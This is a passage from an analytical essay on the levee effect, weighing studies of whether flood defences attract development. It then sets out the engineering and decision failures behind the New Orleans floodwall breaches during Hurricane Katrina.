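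Burby and colleagues report that private insurers paid out $33 per resident for disaster damage to homes in Dade County between 1994 and 2000, and $287 in New Orleans. This period makes Miami look safer than it is because it begins two years after Hurricane Andrew devastated the south of the county. The figures also leave out flood damage to homes, which a growth boundary on wetland should prevent. Federal flood insurance, the better measure, paid out $708 per resident in New Orleans between 1978 and 2002 and much less in Dade, but that period includes a 1995 rainstorm that flooded 20,000 New Orleans homes. Levees don't keep out rain, which collects on the sunken ground behind them.

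Two cities are too small a sample to settle much, so Burby and colleagues also studied 160 metropolitan counties. By 1990, 68 of them had adopted policies to limit urban sprawl, such as growth boundaries; the rest were a random sample of other counties. The worry was that a boundary would push builders onto hazardous land inside it, much as the lake and the swamps had done in New Orleans. The researchers then grouped the counties by whether their state required local plans to deal with natural hazards, as ten states did.

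In states without the requirement, average insured losses per home were $491 in counties with sprawl limits and $306 in the others. In states with the requirement, they were $95 and $190, respectively. The state requirement was also associated with lower losses in a regression that controlled for income and the number of homes. Natural barriers such as coasts and mountains were associated with higher losses, and sprawl policies had no clear effect.

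This is decent evidence that planning rules help, though weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers could not control for how severe the disasters were in each county. Only 45 counties, in at most ten states, had the requirement, so a few quiet years in those states could produce much of the gap. The median loss was $87 per home with the requirement and $176 without it, a smaller difference than between the averages, which suggests a few badly hit counties widened the gap between the averages. Burby and colleagues reply that a companion study of coastal floods controlled for flood frequency and found a similar effect. The county study has no data on levees, either in its losses or among its explanatory factors. It supports Burby's view that governments can stop dangerous building, but it does not show how much of that building levees cause.

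### A smaller city on lower ground

One objection to this account is that New Orleans should have grown if the 1965 levees drew people in. Instead, its population fell from 627,525 in 1960 to about 437,000 just before Katrina.

Campanella calculates that 48% of residents lived above sea level in 1960, and that 62% lived below it by the end of the century. But the number of people on low ground within the city limits fell slightly after the federal project began. About 321,000 lived in the lakeside lowlands in 1960, while 62% of the city's population in 2000 is about 300,000. The share on low ground rose because the high ground lost residents faster.

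Flood exposure clearly rose across the New Orleans region as a whole, even though the city lost a net 143,000 residents between 1960 and 2000, mostly middle-class white people who moved to Jefferson, St Bernard and St Tammany parishes or further away. Much of Jefferson is drained swamp too, and some of its land is now 10 to 12 feet below sea level. The metropolitan area's suburban population grew from about 240,000 in 1960 to about 850,000 in 2000, although the later figure covers more parishes.

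Campanella says that people left the city for social and economic reasons, not because they feared floods. Ikeda and Gordon point to poverty and crime. Many American cities without levees lost middle-class residents to their suburbs in the same years, so it is hard to blame levees for the departures. Levees don't seem to have drawn people to the region either. By Ikeda and Gordon's figures, the metropolitan area grew by an average of 18.8% a decade from 1900 to 1960, 14.5% from 1960 to 1980 and only 1.5% from 1980 to 2000.

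Levees could influence where in the region people lived. There was higher land north of the lake, and by 1960 a toll bridge led to it. Without pumps and levees on the south shore, more of the suburbs would probably have grown on that higher land, and fewer people would have lived in the basin.

### How much was due to the levees

The federal hurricane project, Interstate 10 and flood insurance cannot explain why 321,000 people lived in the lowlands in 1960, because all three came later. People had settled there because of the pumps and the older levees. Land below the level of the lake needs both, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them. But if one of them triggered the settlement, it was the pumps, since river levees had stood for most of two centuries without drawing many people into the swamp.

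In the early 1960s New Orleans East already had low levees around it, but almost nobody lived there. It had no major drainage system and no interstate. Drainage, the highway and stronger levees then arrived within a few years of each other, and people moved in. In St Charles Parish, the Corps blamed slow growth near the lake on the lack of both flood protection and drainage. Only 9,800 people lived in the part of the parish it studied in 1960, compared with 133,000 in neighbouring Jefferson, which had a levee and pumps. But St Charles is also further from the city, which explains part of the gap.

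Nobody seems to have measured how many of these homes people would have built without the levees. In the old swamp it must be few, because no one could have lived there. The example town in the arithmetic above existed before its wall, so the wall could prevent losses. Until the pumps and levees arrived, the swamp held almost nothing that a flood could damage, so they made possible almost every later flood loss there. But the land also housed half the city for decades, and those residents would otherwise have had to live somewhere else, perhaps at greater cost.

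### Who lived lowest

Before the pumps, richer people generally lived on higher ground and the poor lived at the bottom of the slope. Drainage muddled this pattern, as families with money moved to the new subdivisions by the lake. The strip nearest the lake stood on fill and was higher than the old swamp behind it. In the 1947 storm, water that came over the seawall ran across the fill and down into the lower neighbourhoods.

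Kates and colleagues stress that the poor stayed in the old city, often in low areas that others had left for the suburbs. Campanella describes a different movement after 1960, when about 121,000 residents, many of them middle-class Black families, moved from older and higher neighbourhoods to low subdivisions in the north and east. They wanted larger plots, modern houses and less congestion. Landlords there also had plenty of apartments for tenants with government rent vouchers. In New Orleans East, almost all the houses of the 1970s stood at ground level, on some of the lowest land in the city. The white families who had left for Jefferson often lived on land just as low.

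## Whether levees attract building elsewhere

New Orleans is only one city, and its levees, pumps and highway were built too close together in time for anyone to separate their effects. Researchers can learn more by comparing many levees built in different places and years, but governments don't place levees at random. If engineers tend to protect land that is about to be developed anyway, as the Corps thought it was doing around Lake Pontchartrain, building will speed up after the levee even if the levee itself attracts no building.

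Economists mostly deal with this through a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how much building sped up on protected land after the levee, then subtract how much it sped up over the same years on land without a levee. This removes the effect of anything that influences both places equally, such as a national housing boom, but not of anything that affects only the protected land, such as a new highway or a developer who lobbied for the levee because he already planned to build there.

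### Faster building behind new levees

The broadest American test covers thousands of levee systems. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (*Nature Sustainability*, 2023), Ding, Lin and colleagues matched the federal levee inventory with about 70 years of annual land-use records. They aligned the levees by construction date and fitted straight lines to the growth of urban land before and after. They found that urban expansion accelerated by 62% in the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

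The 62% is an increase in the speed of building, and the effect on the amount of building is much smaller. If the urban area behind a levee was growing each year by 1% of its size when the levee went up, after thirty years it would be 49% larger at the accelerated rate and 39% larger at the county's rate. The levee would therefore have added about 7% to what would have stood there anyway. If the initial growth was 2% a year, it would have added 11%. However long the two rates last, the levee can't add more than 26%, because the accelerated rate is only 1.26 times the county's (1.62 ÷ 1.29).

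These figures are close to the 5 to 10% that Merz and colleagues suggested for American flood plains. They are also below the break-even growth in the example town, even in its worst case, where that growth is 1.52 times. The average levee in Ding's data probably made the worst flood somewhat more expensive without coming close to raising average losses. However, the data measure urban area, so they miss any rise in the value of property on each acre, and an average is a poor guide to places like New Orleans East, where almost nobody lived beforehand.

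The raw data are also messy, and in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built. The effect was stronger in the central and western states. It weakened over time and reversed from the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues think regulation may explain the reversal. The dates fit, since Congress made federal flood insurance compulsory for many mortgaged homes on flood plains in 1973. But an accredited levee exempts the land behind it from that requirement, which ought to have made levees more attractive to developers. The mix of levees may have changed too. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, show that the Corps's levee building peaked in the 1960s, so the later levees are fewer and may protect a different sort of place.

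Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, studied houses rather than urban land. They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts such as homes built per year, to compare areas before and after they gained a levee with areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50%. The effect shrank with time but was still detectable decades later. By the same arithmetic, a 50% faster building rate that never faded would add 12 to 19% to the housing stock after thirty years.

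Comparing protected areas with unprotected ones can overstate how much building a levee causes if the levee moves houses instead of adding them. Suppose two areas would each have gained 100 new homes, but a levee around one draws 20 homes away from the other. The protected area then gains 120 homes and the unprotected one 80, a 50% gap, although the region still gains 200 in total. The move raises flood risk if the 20 homes would otherwise have been built on a hill, but it probably makes their owners safer if they would have been built on an unprotected flood plain.

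*Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019), a doctoral thesis, uses property-tax records to compare protected and unprotected residential land in eight American cities before and after levee construction. It concludes that levees are associated with a rise in the value of homes at risk, but eight cities are too few to draw strong conclusions about the typical levee.

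The study covering the longest period, *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025), follows neighbourhoods in 59 metropolitan areas from 1940 to 2010 to see what happened to those that gained levees after the Flood Control Act of 1936. Ouazad and Kahn prefer to compare neighbourhoods just inside the boundary of a protected area with those just outside. The ground rises gradually there, so the physical danger is much the same on both sides, but officials describe it differently. House values inside the boundary were 15 to 21% lower in 1940 and later largely caught up.

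The population result depends on the method. At the boundary, protected neighbourhoods grew denser up to 2010. When Ouazad and Kahn instead compared every protected neighbourhood with the rest of its county, the protected ones gained people and homes for about four decades, but by 2000 the effect had turned negative. Ding's data show a similar reversal about twenty years earlier.

Ouazad and Kahn also consider people who move before there is a levee. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used flood plains to illustrate a general problem with government promises. A government may prefer that nobody builds on the plain, but people know it will protect the houses there once there are enough of them, so they build and then the government builds a levee. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that cannot commit to a long-term plan builds a substantially larger levee system,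 and three to four times as many people move onto the flood plain. If people behave this way, a before-and-after comparison will understate the levee effect, because it counts the early arrivals as people who would have come anyway.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, and the newest comes from two global analyses published in 2026. In *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that between 2000 and 2020 economic output per square kilometre grew 4.51 times as fast on flood plains protected against at least the 100-year flood as on those with less than 10-year protection. They attribute this to the levee effect. But rich and fast-growing places can afford better levees and have more reason to build them, so the ratio would be large even if levees attracted no building.

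Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. Over the past four decades, towns grew substantially faster behind levees than on unprotected land. Levees still protected a large part of the flood-plain population and slowed the growth in the number of people exposed to floods. Population growth has since offset most of that gain, and about as many people behind levees are exposed to floods today as in earlier decades without levees. The number would probably be higher still if the levees had not been built.

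### The edge of the flood map

The mapped edge of a flood plain can create the same false confidence as a levee. American rules on insurance and construction apply only inside the mapped 100-year flood plain, so a house a few metres outside looks safe to its owner. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) measured developed land in successive 250-metre strips outside that edge in 2,330 counties. The nearest strip held 24% of all the developed land in 2019, and they project that it will contain about 22% of new development up to 2060.

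Their own figures give little evidence that the map attracts building. In 2019 buildings, roads and other development covered 15% of the strip just outside the flood plain and 14% of the next one out, so development was barely denser beside the line. Between 2001 and 2019 the developed area grew by 18% in the nearest strip and by 17 to 20% in every zone outside the flood plain. It grew more slowly inside the line, by 13%, which suggests that the rules do hold some building back. American towns grew up beside rivers long before anyone mapped the flood plains, and that alone would put a lot of development near the edge. To show that the map attracts building, a study would have to compare the same land before and after the line was drawn.

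Agopian, Hino and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, reached a similarly reassuring conclusion for 18,548 communities. Their index is the share of a community's new development that went into the mapped flood plain, divided by the flood plain's share of the community's developable land. If 40% of the developable land is flood plain and 20% of new development goes there, the index is 0.5. Placing buildings at random would give an index of 1. Americans built 844,000 homes in flood plains between 2001 and 2019, but only 26% of communities had an index above 1.

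That is good evidence against the idea that Americans build recklessly on flood plains everywhere. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of levees, because the federal maps leave out land behind accredited ones. A town that put all its new houses behind such a levee, and none on the rest of its flood plain, would score zero, as if it had not built on the flood plain at all.

### What buyers pay and whether they insure

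If levees attract people, buyers should pay more for protected homes. Bradt and Aldy compared sales of the same houses before and after the Corps built levees near them, using only levees finished since 1990. Protection raised prices by 2.8% on average. Levees also push water onto neighbouring land, and prices there fell by up to 1.1%. Across all the projects, the gains totalled $862 million and the losses $631 million.

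A 2.8% rise in house prices is easier to reconcile with a 50% jump in construction if the levee raises only the value of the land. On a $200,000 house whose plot is worth $40,000, a 2.8% rise is $5,600, or 14% of the price of the plot, which is large enough to influence a developer. The levee may also relieve developers of flood-plain building rules, which could matter to them more than the price.

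The net gain of $231 million is small compared with the roughly $4.7 billion that federal, state and local governments have spent on these levees. Where Bradt and Aldy could establish a project's cost, it usually exceeded the benefit, although the Corps aims for benefits of 2.5 times the cost. They counted only benefits to homes, however, and Pinter's group found that most of the savings from the Sny Island levees went to farming. About 30% of the projects also pushed risk into another county, where the officials who asked for the levee had no voters.

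Insurance is better evidence of how residents judge the danger. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, tracked the number of federal flood policies around levees as the levees were built. Only 24% of the levees in the national inventory have a construction date, which left 165 for the main analysis. The number of households with insurance fell by 20% after construction. Accreditation, the later step at which the government lowers premiums and lifts the requirement to insure, made no further difference, so households seem to have responded to the levee itself. This seems to conflict with Longenecker's conclusion that accreditation leaves homes more vulnerable by ending compulsory insurance. One explanation is that many households were already ignoring the requirement.

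Dropping a policy can be sensible, so the 20% is not necessarily a measure of complacency. In the example town, the wall cut a family's average flood loss from $3,200 a year to $1,200, which made insurance a bad buy if the premium stayed at $3,200. But a family that drops its policy loses cover for the large flood, which still destroys 60% of the house. A survey by Ludy and Kondolf in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta suggests that people do misjudge the remaining risk, since residents behind a 200-year levee ignored or badly underestimated it. Whatever the families' reasons for dropping cover, more of the town's loss falls on uninsured people when the wall fails.

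### Deaths on the Jamuna

Hardly any of this research deals with deaths. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh is useful for comparison because an embankment has run along its west bank, but not its east, since the 1960s. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, compared a protected rural area on the west bank with an unprotected one opposite, and the town of Sirajganj with the less well protected town of Gaibandha.

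People concentrated where protection was better. In one pair of districts, the protected side had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was adding 22 a year, while the other side had 1,100 and was adding 10. Sirajganj and the other town grew at similar rates before the embankment, but Sirajganj grew much faster afterwards. It is hard to know how much of this the embankment caused, because the government strengthened it at Sirajganj in the 1990s, when the town was already the larger of the two and had more to protect.

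In 2017 the Jamuna rose higher than at any time in the previous century, flooding 59% of the protected land and 55% of the unprotected land. Three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the towns, two per 100,000 died in Sirajganj and one per 100,000 in Gaibandha. Ferdous and colleagues attribute the pattern to the levee effect, but warn that the differences are limited and that the places differ in other ways, such as literacy.

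They could have been even more cautious. With about 111,000 people in the protected rural area and 160,000 in Sirajganj, those rates amount to six or seven deaths. In the other two places they amount to about two. If the embankment made no difference and deaths fell at random across the four populations, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly one time in five. Drownings also tend to come in groups, when a boat capsizes or a house collapses, which makes chance an even more likely explanation. The protected areas suffered less damage in ordinary years, and 42% of their rural households had electricity, compared with 21% in the unprotected rural area.

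### A model of forgetting

Ferdous's explanation for the deaths is that people behind an embankment stop expecting floods. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned that idea into a set of equations, and the group published a simpler version in 2015. Let M be a community's memory of floods, and let N be how densely people have settled the flood plain, as a share of the most it could hold. A flood that destroys a share F of the property makes M jump by F × N, the total damage. Between floods,

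dM/dt = −μM

dN/dt = ρ[1 − N(1 + αM)]

Memory of floods, M, fades at a constant rate μ. Settlement density moves towards 1/(1 + αM) at a speed that depends on ρ. This target density is highest when nobody remembers a flood and lower when people do, and α measures how strongly memory discourages settlement.

Suppose μ is 0.05 a year, so memory halves about every 14 years. Without its wall, the example town floods every nine years on average, and 64% of the memory is left after nine years. With the wall, the average gap between floods is 100 years, after which less than 1% is left. If α is 5, a memory of 0.2 limits settlement to half the maximum. Once the memory has gone, people fill the flood plain. When a flood overtops the levee, the community raises it according to how far the water rose above it, as New Orleans once did by building one foot above the last high water. The average gap between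 floods then gets longer.

The model assumes that everybody shares one memory of floods, that only damage creates it, and that only memory restrains building. It leaves out land prices, planners, insurance and flood maps. The levee effect follows from those assumptions, so a simulation that produces it is no evidence that it happens in real places. The paper presents the model as a formal statement of plausible hypotheses, which seems right.

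Parts of the model can still be checked. Vinnakota and Ziff cite several studies in which a flood, or even news coverage of one, led more people to buy insurance, but only for a short time. This matches the jump and fade that the first equation describes. The timing of construction fits less well. If people build because they have forgotten past floods, building should start slowly after a levee goes up and speed up as memories fade. Georgic and Klaiber found that new levees raised building sharply and that the effect then shrank. This looks more like developers responding to a levee than residents forgetting past floods, although building would also slow as vacant land ran out.

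### The perversity thesis

The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* that opponents of reform repeatedly claim trying to fix a problem only makes it worse. He called this claim the perversity thesis. The law professor Thomas McGarity discusses it in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Hurricane Katrina and the Perversity Thesis*. He thinks it persuades reasonable people because nobody defends a programme that hurts its own beneficiaries, and that it nearly always depends on a guess about cause and effect that does not hold up under scrutiny.

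His example concerns a lawsuit that environmentalists brought to stop the gates the Corps originally wanted to build between Lake Pontchartrain and the sea. After Katrina, conservative commentators claimed that the environmentalists had caused the flood by suing. McGarity and Douglas Kysar concluded that the gates were highly unlikely to have prevented any of the harm and might have made the flooding worse for people on the seaward side.

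The levee effect has the same form and appeal as the argument McGarity discusses, though McGarity wasn't writing about levees. The politics differ, since Burby and others who stress the effect mostly want governments to do more, through planning rules. McGarity suggests asking a programme's beneficiaries whether it harms them. That is a poor test for levees, because part of the claim is that residents misjudge their own risk.

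To meet Hirschman's warning, a study would have to show that the levee caused the extra harm and that this harm exceeded what the levee prevented. Georgic and Klaiber, and Vinnakota and Ziff, have fairly good evidence of cause, but they measured houses and insurance policies instead of losses. Ferdous and colleagues measured deaths, but their evidence of cause is weak. In Bradt and Aldy's house price data, protected homes gained more value than their neighbours lost, so the levees look like poor value for money but not perverse.

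Pinter's model of Sny Island comes closest to meeting the standard, because it estimates losses with and without the levees. It meets it for some of the homes behind the levees, but not for the district as a whole. Even for those homes, the harm does not depend on anyone having moved in behind the levees.

*Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability* (Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki, 2026) traces a century of works on Japan's Shinano River. A diversion channel finished in 1924 cut the flood risk in the city of Niigata, which then reclaimed land from the river in the 1930s and 1940s. The reclamation narrowed the river, and the authorities had to build a second channel, completed in 1972, to make up for the lost capacity. The paper's highest estimate of the loss from the whole sequence is 12 trillion yen (about $80 billion). The reclamation made the hazard itself worse, which an ordinary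 levee-effect study would miss. But the loss came from a decision to narrow the river, which the first channel made possible but did not force.

Researchers often report the levee effect as well established. Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025 and counted 69.6% as conclusive evidence for the levee effect or the safe development paradox. Only 5.4% reported that it was absent or offset. However, 42.9% of the studies measured only exposure, and they argue that an increase in people or buildings behind a levee is not enough to confirm the effect.

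These percentages correspond to 39 conclusive studies and 24 that looked only at exposure, out of 56, so at least seven studies must be in both groups. By the reviewers' standard, those studies should not count as conclusive. Case studies also tend to cover dramatic places, because researchers have little to write about a levee that held and attracted nobody. The reviewers' standard may be too strict in one respect, because a levee that doubles the property in a flood's path raises the worst loss even if every resident stays alert. Most exposure studies lack a good estimate of how much of that property would have been there without the levee.

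Pinter's practical advice avoids some of this uncertainty. He told UC Davis that a levee makes sense when the people and buildings it protects are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets that test, but Natomas, a largely undeveloped flood plain nearby, does not. The Natomas levee preceded billions of dollars of new building, and Pinter calls it a "field-of-dreams levee". New Orleans East would not have met the test either, because it was almost empty when the Corps planned its levees.

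## How the New Orleans barriers failed in Katrina

About 350 miles of levees and floodwalls surrounded greater New Orleans when Katrina arrived. The storm damaged 169 miles of them and opened about 50 major breaches. Parts of the city flooded because the flood was too big for the walls, as normally happens in the example town, but most of the water in the centre came through walls that still stood several feet higher than the water outside.

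The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed most of the system, set up a task force of about 150 engineers and scientists to investigate the failures. The task force concluded that overtopping and erosion caused all but four of the major breaches. In those four, the ground under a floodwall gave way before the water reached the top. A panel appointed by the American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed this work and gave its own account in *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes and colleagues, 2007).

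Investigators disagree about the cause of one of the two large breaches on the east side of the Industrial Canal, a shipping route through the city. In *Findings and Recommendations* (2006), the Independent Levee Investigation Team, which had funding from the National Science Foundation, blames seepage under the walls for both breaches. The task force thought that one of them had followed overtopping.

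### The canal walls

All four walls were I-walls. An I-wall is a row of interlocking steel sheets driven into the crest of an earth levee, with a concrete wall on top. It has no base, so only the soil around the steel holds it upright. A T-wall, which has a wide concrete base on piles, costs about three times as much.

Three of the breaches were on the canals that carry rainwater from the city's pumps to Lake Pontchartrain, and one was on the Industrial Canal. The task force reconstructed the water levels from photographs, stopped clocks and eyewitness accounts. *Overview of New Orleans Levee Failures*, by the Corps engineers Sills, Vroman and colleagues (2008), gives the results.

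| Breach | Time of failure | Water level (feet) | Top of wall (feet) | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Canal, east bank, north | 4:30–5:00 am | 10.2 | above 10.2 | marsh soil |
| 17th Street Canal | about 6:30 am | 7.3 | 12.5 | soft clay |
| London Avenue Canal, north | 7:00–7:30 am | 8.9 | 12.9 | loose sand |
| London Avenue Canal, south | 7:00–8:00 am | 9.5 | 12.9 | sand, which washed out |

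At the 17th Street Canal, the levee stood on peat with very soft clay below it. The rising water pushed the wall towards the houses, and a crack opened between the wall's buried steel sheets and the canal side of the levee. Water ran down into the crack and pressed on the steel as well as the exposed concrete. The canal side of the levee no longer helped to hold the wall, so the landward side had to resist the whole force. It slid across the clay and took the wall with it. One section was leaning by about 6:30 am, and the breach grew to 450 feet wide.

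Engineers describe the margin against such a slide with a factor of safety, the force the soil can resist divided by the force pushing on it. The levee slides when the factor falls below 1. The designers aimed for 1.3, while the Corps's guidance for long-term conditions called for 1.4 to 1.5. They assumed that the clay had a strength of 0.19 tons per square foot, but near the breach it was about 0.13. They overestimated it partly because they took their samples along the centre line of the levee, where the weight of the bank had squeezed the clay and strengthened it. They also left out the water-filled crack, which Andersen and colleagues estimate cut the factor by about 30%. Sills and colleagues estimate about 25%.

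Either mistake alone could have used up the whole safety margin. Multiplying the safety factor of 1.3 by 0.7 for the crack gives 0.91, and multiplying it by 0.13/0.19 for the weak clay gives 0.89. With both mistakes, the factor is about 0.62. The arithmetic is rough because the clay provided only part of the resistance, but it helps explain why the wall failed with the water five feet below the top.

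The London Avenue Canal ran over sand. At the southern breach, water seeped through the sand under the levee and pushed up on the marsh soil behind it until the soil burst. The escaping water carried tons of sand into the neighbourhood and undermined the wall. At the northern breach, Andersen and colleagues report a factor of safety of about 2.0 without a crack and 1.0 with one, so the crack alone could have made a sound wall fail. The designers had assumed that fine mud on the canal bed would keep water out of the sand, so they ended the steel sheets about 10 feet into a 35-foot layer of sand. Sheets driven through the whole layer would have been a second barrier to the seepage.

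The Orleans Canal, which lies between the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, had similar walls and survived. Near its pumping station, builders had left a short stretch five or six feet lower than the rest because local agencies had not agreed how to finish it. Water poured into the city there, so the canal did not rise as far. The Independent Levee Investigation Team thinks more sections of wall on the other two canals were close to collapse when the breaches lowered the water beside them.

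### The load test of 1985

Twenty years before Katrina, the Corps tested a full-size I-wall in the Atchafalaya Basin, a part of Louisiana with similar soft soils, by pumping water against it. The Corps wanted to know how deep the steel sheets had to go, because shorter sheets cost less. The wall moved nearly 3 inches at ground level, and the test report warned that "failure may have been imminent". Corps officials still concluded that in poor soil, driving the sheets past a certain depth added little stability during a short storm.

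Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board*, argue that the Corps misread the test and then drove sheet piles only 17 feet deep where they needed to be 31 to 46 feet deep, which saved about $100 million. The test crew had draped a tarpaulin over the place where a crack would have opened, so nobody saw one.

Sills and colleagues are less sure that the data could have revealed the crack. They call the data inconclusive, because the one reliable pressure gauge in the soil would have given much the same reading with or without a crack. This is a fair defence of missing the crack but a weaker one of the shorter sheets, because the wall's movement did not match what the design method predicted. A follow-up analysis in 1989 traced that movement to soil deep below the wall and recommended checking the stability of the whole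 slope.

The canal walls went up between 1993 and 1999. In the late 1990s, computer modelling of the same test showed that a crack could open and fill with water, but nobody went back to check the existing walls. Nobody outside the Corps had reviewed the test. The Corps had disbanded its board of outside soil experts in 1978 to save money.

### Levees that washed away

Levees of compacted clay with good grass cover mostly survived Katrina, even where the surge went over them. The worst damage was to levees made from sand, silt and shell that dredgers had dug out of nearby shipping channels. Eleven miles of levee facing Lake Borgne, a bay east of the city, contained a lot of this material. Large parts of it were also several feet too low, because the Corps was still waiting for the money to finish it. The rising surge washed long stretches away, crossed a swamp and flowed over a lower inner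 levee into St Bernard Parish. The Independent Levee Investigation Team believes that if the surge had flowed over the outer levee without washing it away, the swamp would have absorbed most of the water.

Water that went over an I-wall fell on the landward side and dug a trench in the soil that held the wall up. A strip of concrete at the foot of the wall might have prevented this at little extra cost. The Corps believed Congress had authorised it to protect the city only up to the design storm, and that armouring the landward side would have meant planning for a bigger one.

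Many crests were lower than intended. The designers had set the heights relative to local sea level, but the builders measured from a lower national survey datum, so the canal walls were 1 to 2 feet too low from the start. The designs also made no allowance for the sinking ground. The Corps's New Orleans office received updated survey marks in 1985 but decided to keep using the old ones, according to *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), a history the Corps commissioned. Staff thought that raising the finished sections would be impractical and too expensive, and that raising only the new ones would leave the protection uneven.

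At the Industrial Canal, the water peaked about 1.7 feet above the tops of the walls and levees, which stood more than 2 feet below their intended height. At the intended height, only waves would have come over. The task force attributed 46 breaches to overtopping and four to bad foundations. Those counts are a poor guide to how many breaches happened beyond the design level, because building errors and neglect caused some of the overtopping.

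It is unclear whether Katrina was rarer than the storm the Corps had planned for. Andersen and colleagues put Katrina's return period between 50 and 500 years, and the Corps's design storm had a return period of about 200 years. The Corps based its design storm on hurricanes up to 1956. In 1969 Hurricane Camille was more severe than the worst storm the Corps had considered possible in the area, and government meteorologists revised their figures in 1979. The Corps kept using the old figures, partly because it feared that changing them would add cost and delay.

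By the early 1990s, staff in the Corps' New Orleans office knew in general terms that the project would not give the protection Congress had authorised. Woolley and Shabman found no record that the staff formally told Corps headquarters, Congress or the local levee boards before 2005. Meanwhile, the annual budget papers described the main eastern sections as more than 90% complete. Nobody had given New Orleans residents the information they needed to judge the danger, although accounts of the levee effect usually blame residents for forgetting about floods.

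### What the breaches added

The task force estimated that about two-thirds of the flooding came through breaches and the rest from rain and overtopping. Sills and colleagues report that the basin in the centre of the city took in about 105,000 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), 66% of it through breaches. They put the total for the basin to the east, which includes St Bernard Parish and the Lower Ninth Ward, at 429,000 acre-feet, 63% of it through breaches.

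The Independent Levee Investigation Team attributes 80 to 85% of the floodwater in the centre to the three drainage canal breaches alone. Most of the difference between this estimate and the task force's probably comes from rain, which was 21% of the task force's total. Excluding rain, breaches account for about 84% of the water in the task force's estimate. The drainage canal breaches also cut below sea level, so water kept running in for three days after the surge had passed. The breaches on the west side of the Industrial Canal were shallower, and water stopped flowing through them within hours.

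Direct damage to homes, businesses and public buildings came to about $21 billion, and damage to roads, power, water and other infrastructure to another $6 billion or more. When the task force modelled the same storm with no breaches and working pumps, the $21 billion fell to about $10 billion. Two-thirds less water reduced the damage by only about half, presumably because a few feet of water is enough to ruin much of a house. A $10 billion loss would still have been the worst property loss in the city's history.

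The New Orleans area had nearly 100 pumping stations, but only about 16% of their total capacity ran during and after the storm, and not where the flooding was worst. Many engines needed mains electricity, which failed early. Jefferson and St Bernard parishes had evacuated nearly all their pump operators because the stations could not withstand a hurricane, and in Jefferson water flowed backwards through some of the idle pumps into the streets. In central New Orleans, the stations emptied into the canals that had broken open, so running the pumps would have sent the water back into the city.

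Counts of the dead differ because they cover different places and dates. Andersen and colleagues give 1,118 confirmed deaths in Louisiana as of 2 August 2006, plus 135 people missing and presumed dead, a total of 1,253. The Independent Levee Investigation Team, writing two days earlier, gives 1,293 deaths in New Orleans and southern Louisiana and 306 in southern Mississippi, with about 300 people still missing. The National Hurricane Center's 2023 figure of 1,392 covers every state the storm hit.

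These counts include people who drowned and people who died of infected wounds, of carbon monoxide from generators, or while waiting for food, water or medical care. People over 70 accounted for 60% of the deaths, and more than 30 residents drowned in one nursing home. In the task force's model, nearly two-thirds of the deaths would not have happened if the barriers had held and the pumps had run. If that share applies to the 1,253 deaths in Louisiana, the failures caused about 800 of them.

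The hurricane defences had failed once in 40 years, and about 1,000 people died when they did. Andersen and colleagues compared this record with the frequency-fatality guidelines that the US Bureau of Reclamation uses for major dams. Under those guidelines, a dam that threatened so many people should fail no more than once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years. One disaster is thin evidence of a failure rate, but even a system that failed once in 500 years would fail 200 times as often as the more lenient end of that range allows. Andersen and colleagues caution that people may not judge levees by the same standard as dams, because the two differ in size, in resilience and in how fast an emergency develops. But nobody had calculated the risk before Katrina, so residents had no chance to say whether they would accept it.

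### The barrier plan and the lawsuit

Some commentators blamed the flood on a lawsuit over the gates in the Corps's original plan, which would have kept most of a surge out of Lake Pontchartrain. Fishing and wildlife agencies, boat owners and people on the north shore objected to the gates. In the mid-1970s a local group, Save Our Wetlands, sued, arguing that the Corps had not properly studied the environmental effects. The Corps's biological analysis had relied on a single telephone call to a marine biologist. In December 1977 the judge agreed with the group and halted construction until the Corps produced a better study, and in March 1978 let everything except the gates go ahead.

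Schoenbrod, a law professor, made the case against the environmentalists in *The Lawsuit That Sank New Orleans*. The suit did delay work on some lakefront levees and on the canals, because the heights they needed depended on whether there would be gates, and the Corps did not formally drop the gates until 1985.

The rest of the argument is weak. The suit was brought under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). McGarity and Kysar (2006) reconstructed the decisions in *Did NEPA Drown New Orleans?* and found that the judge had left the Corps free to return with a better study, and that public opposition and rising costs then helped to end the plan. McGarity belongs to an organisation that defends environmental regulation, but a writer in National Review, a conservative magazine, also concluded that no legal barrier would have remained once the Corps had revised its study.

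According to its own records, the Corps expected in 1971 to finish the project in 1978. By 1976, before the injunction, it had moved the date to 1991, and the estimated cost had risen from about $80 million to more than $350 million. In 1980 its staff estimated that the version with gates would cost $445 million to $552 million and the version with higher levees $416 million.

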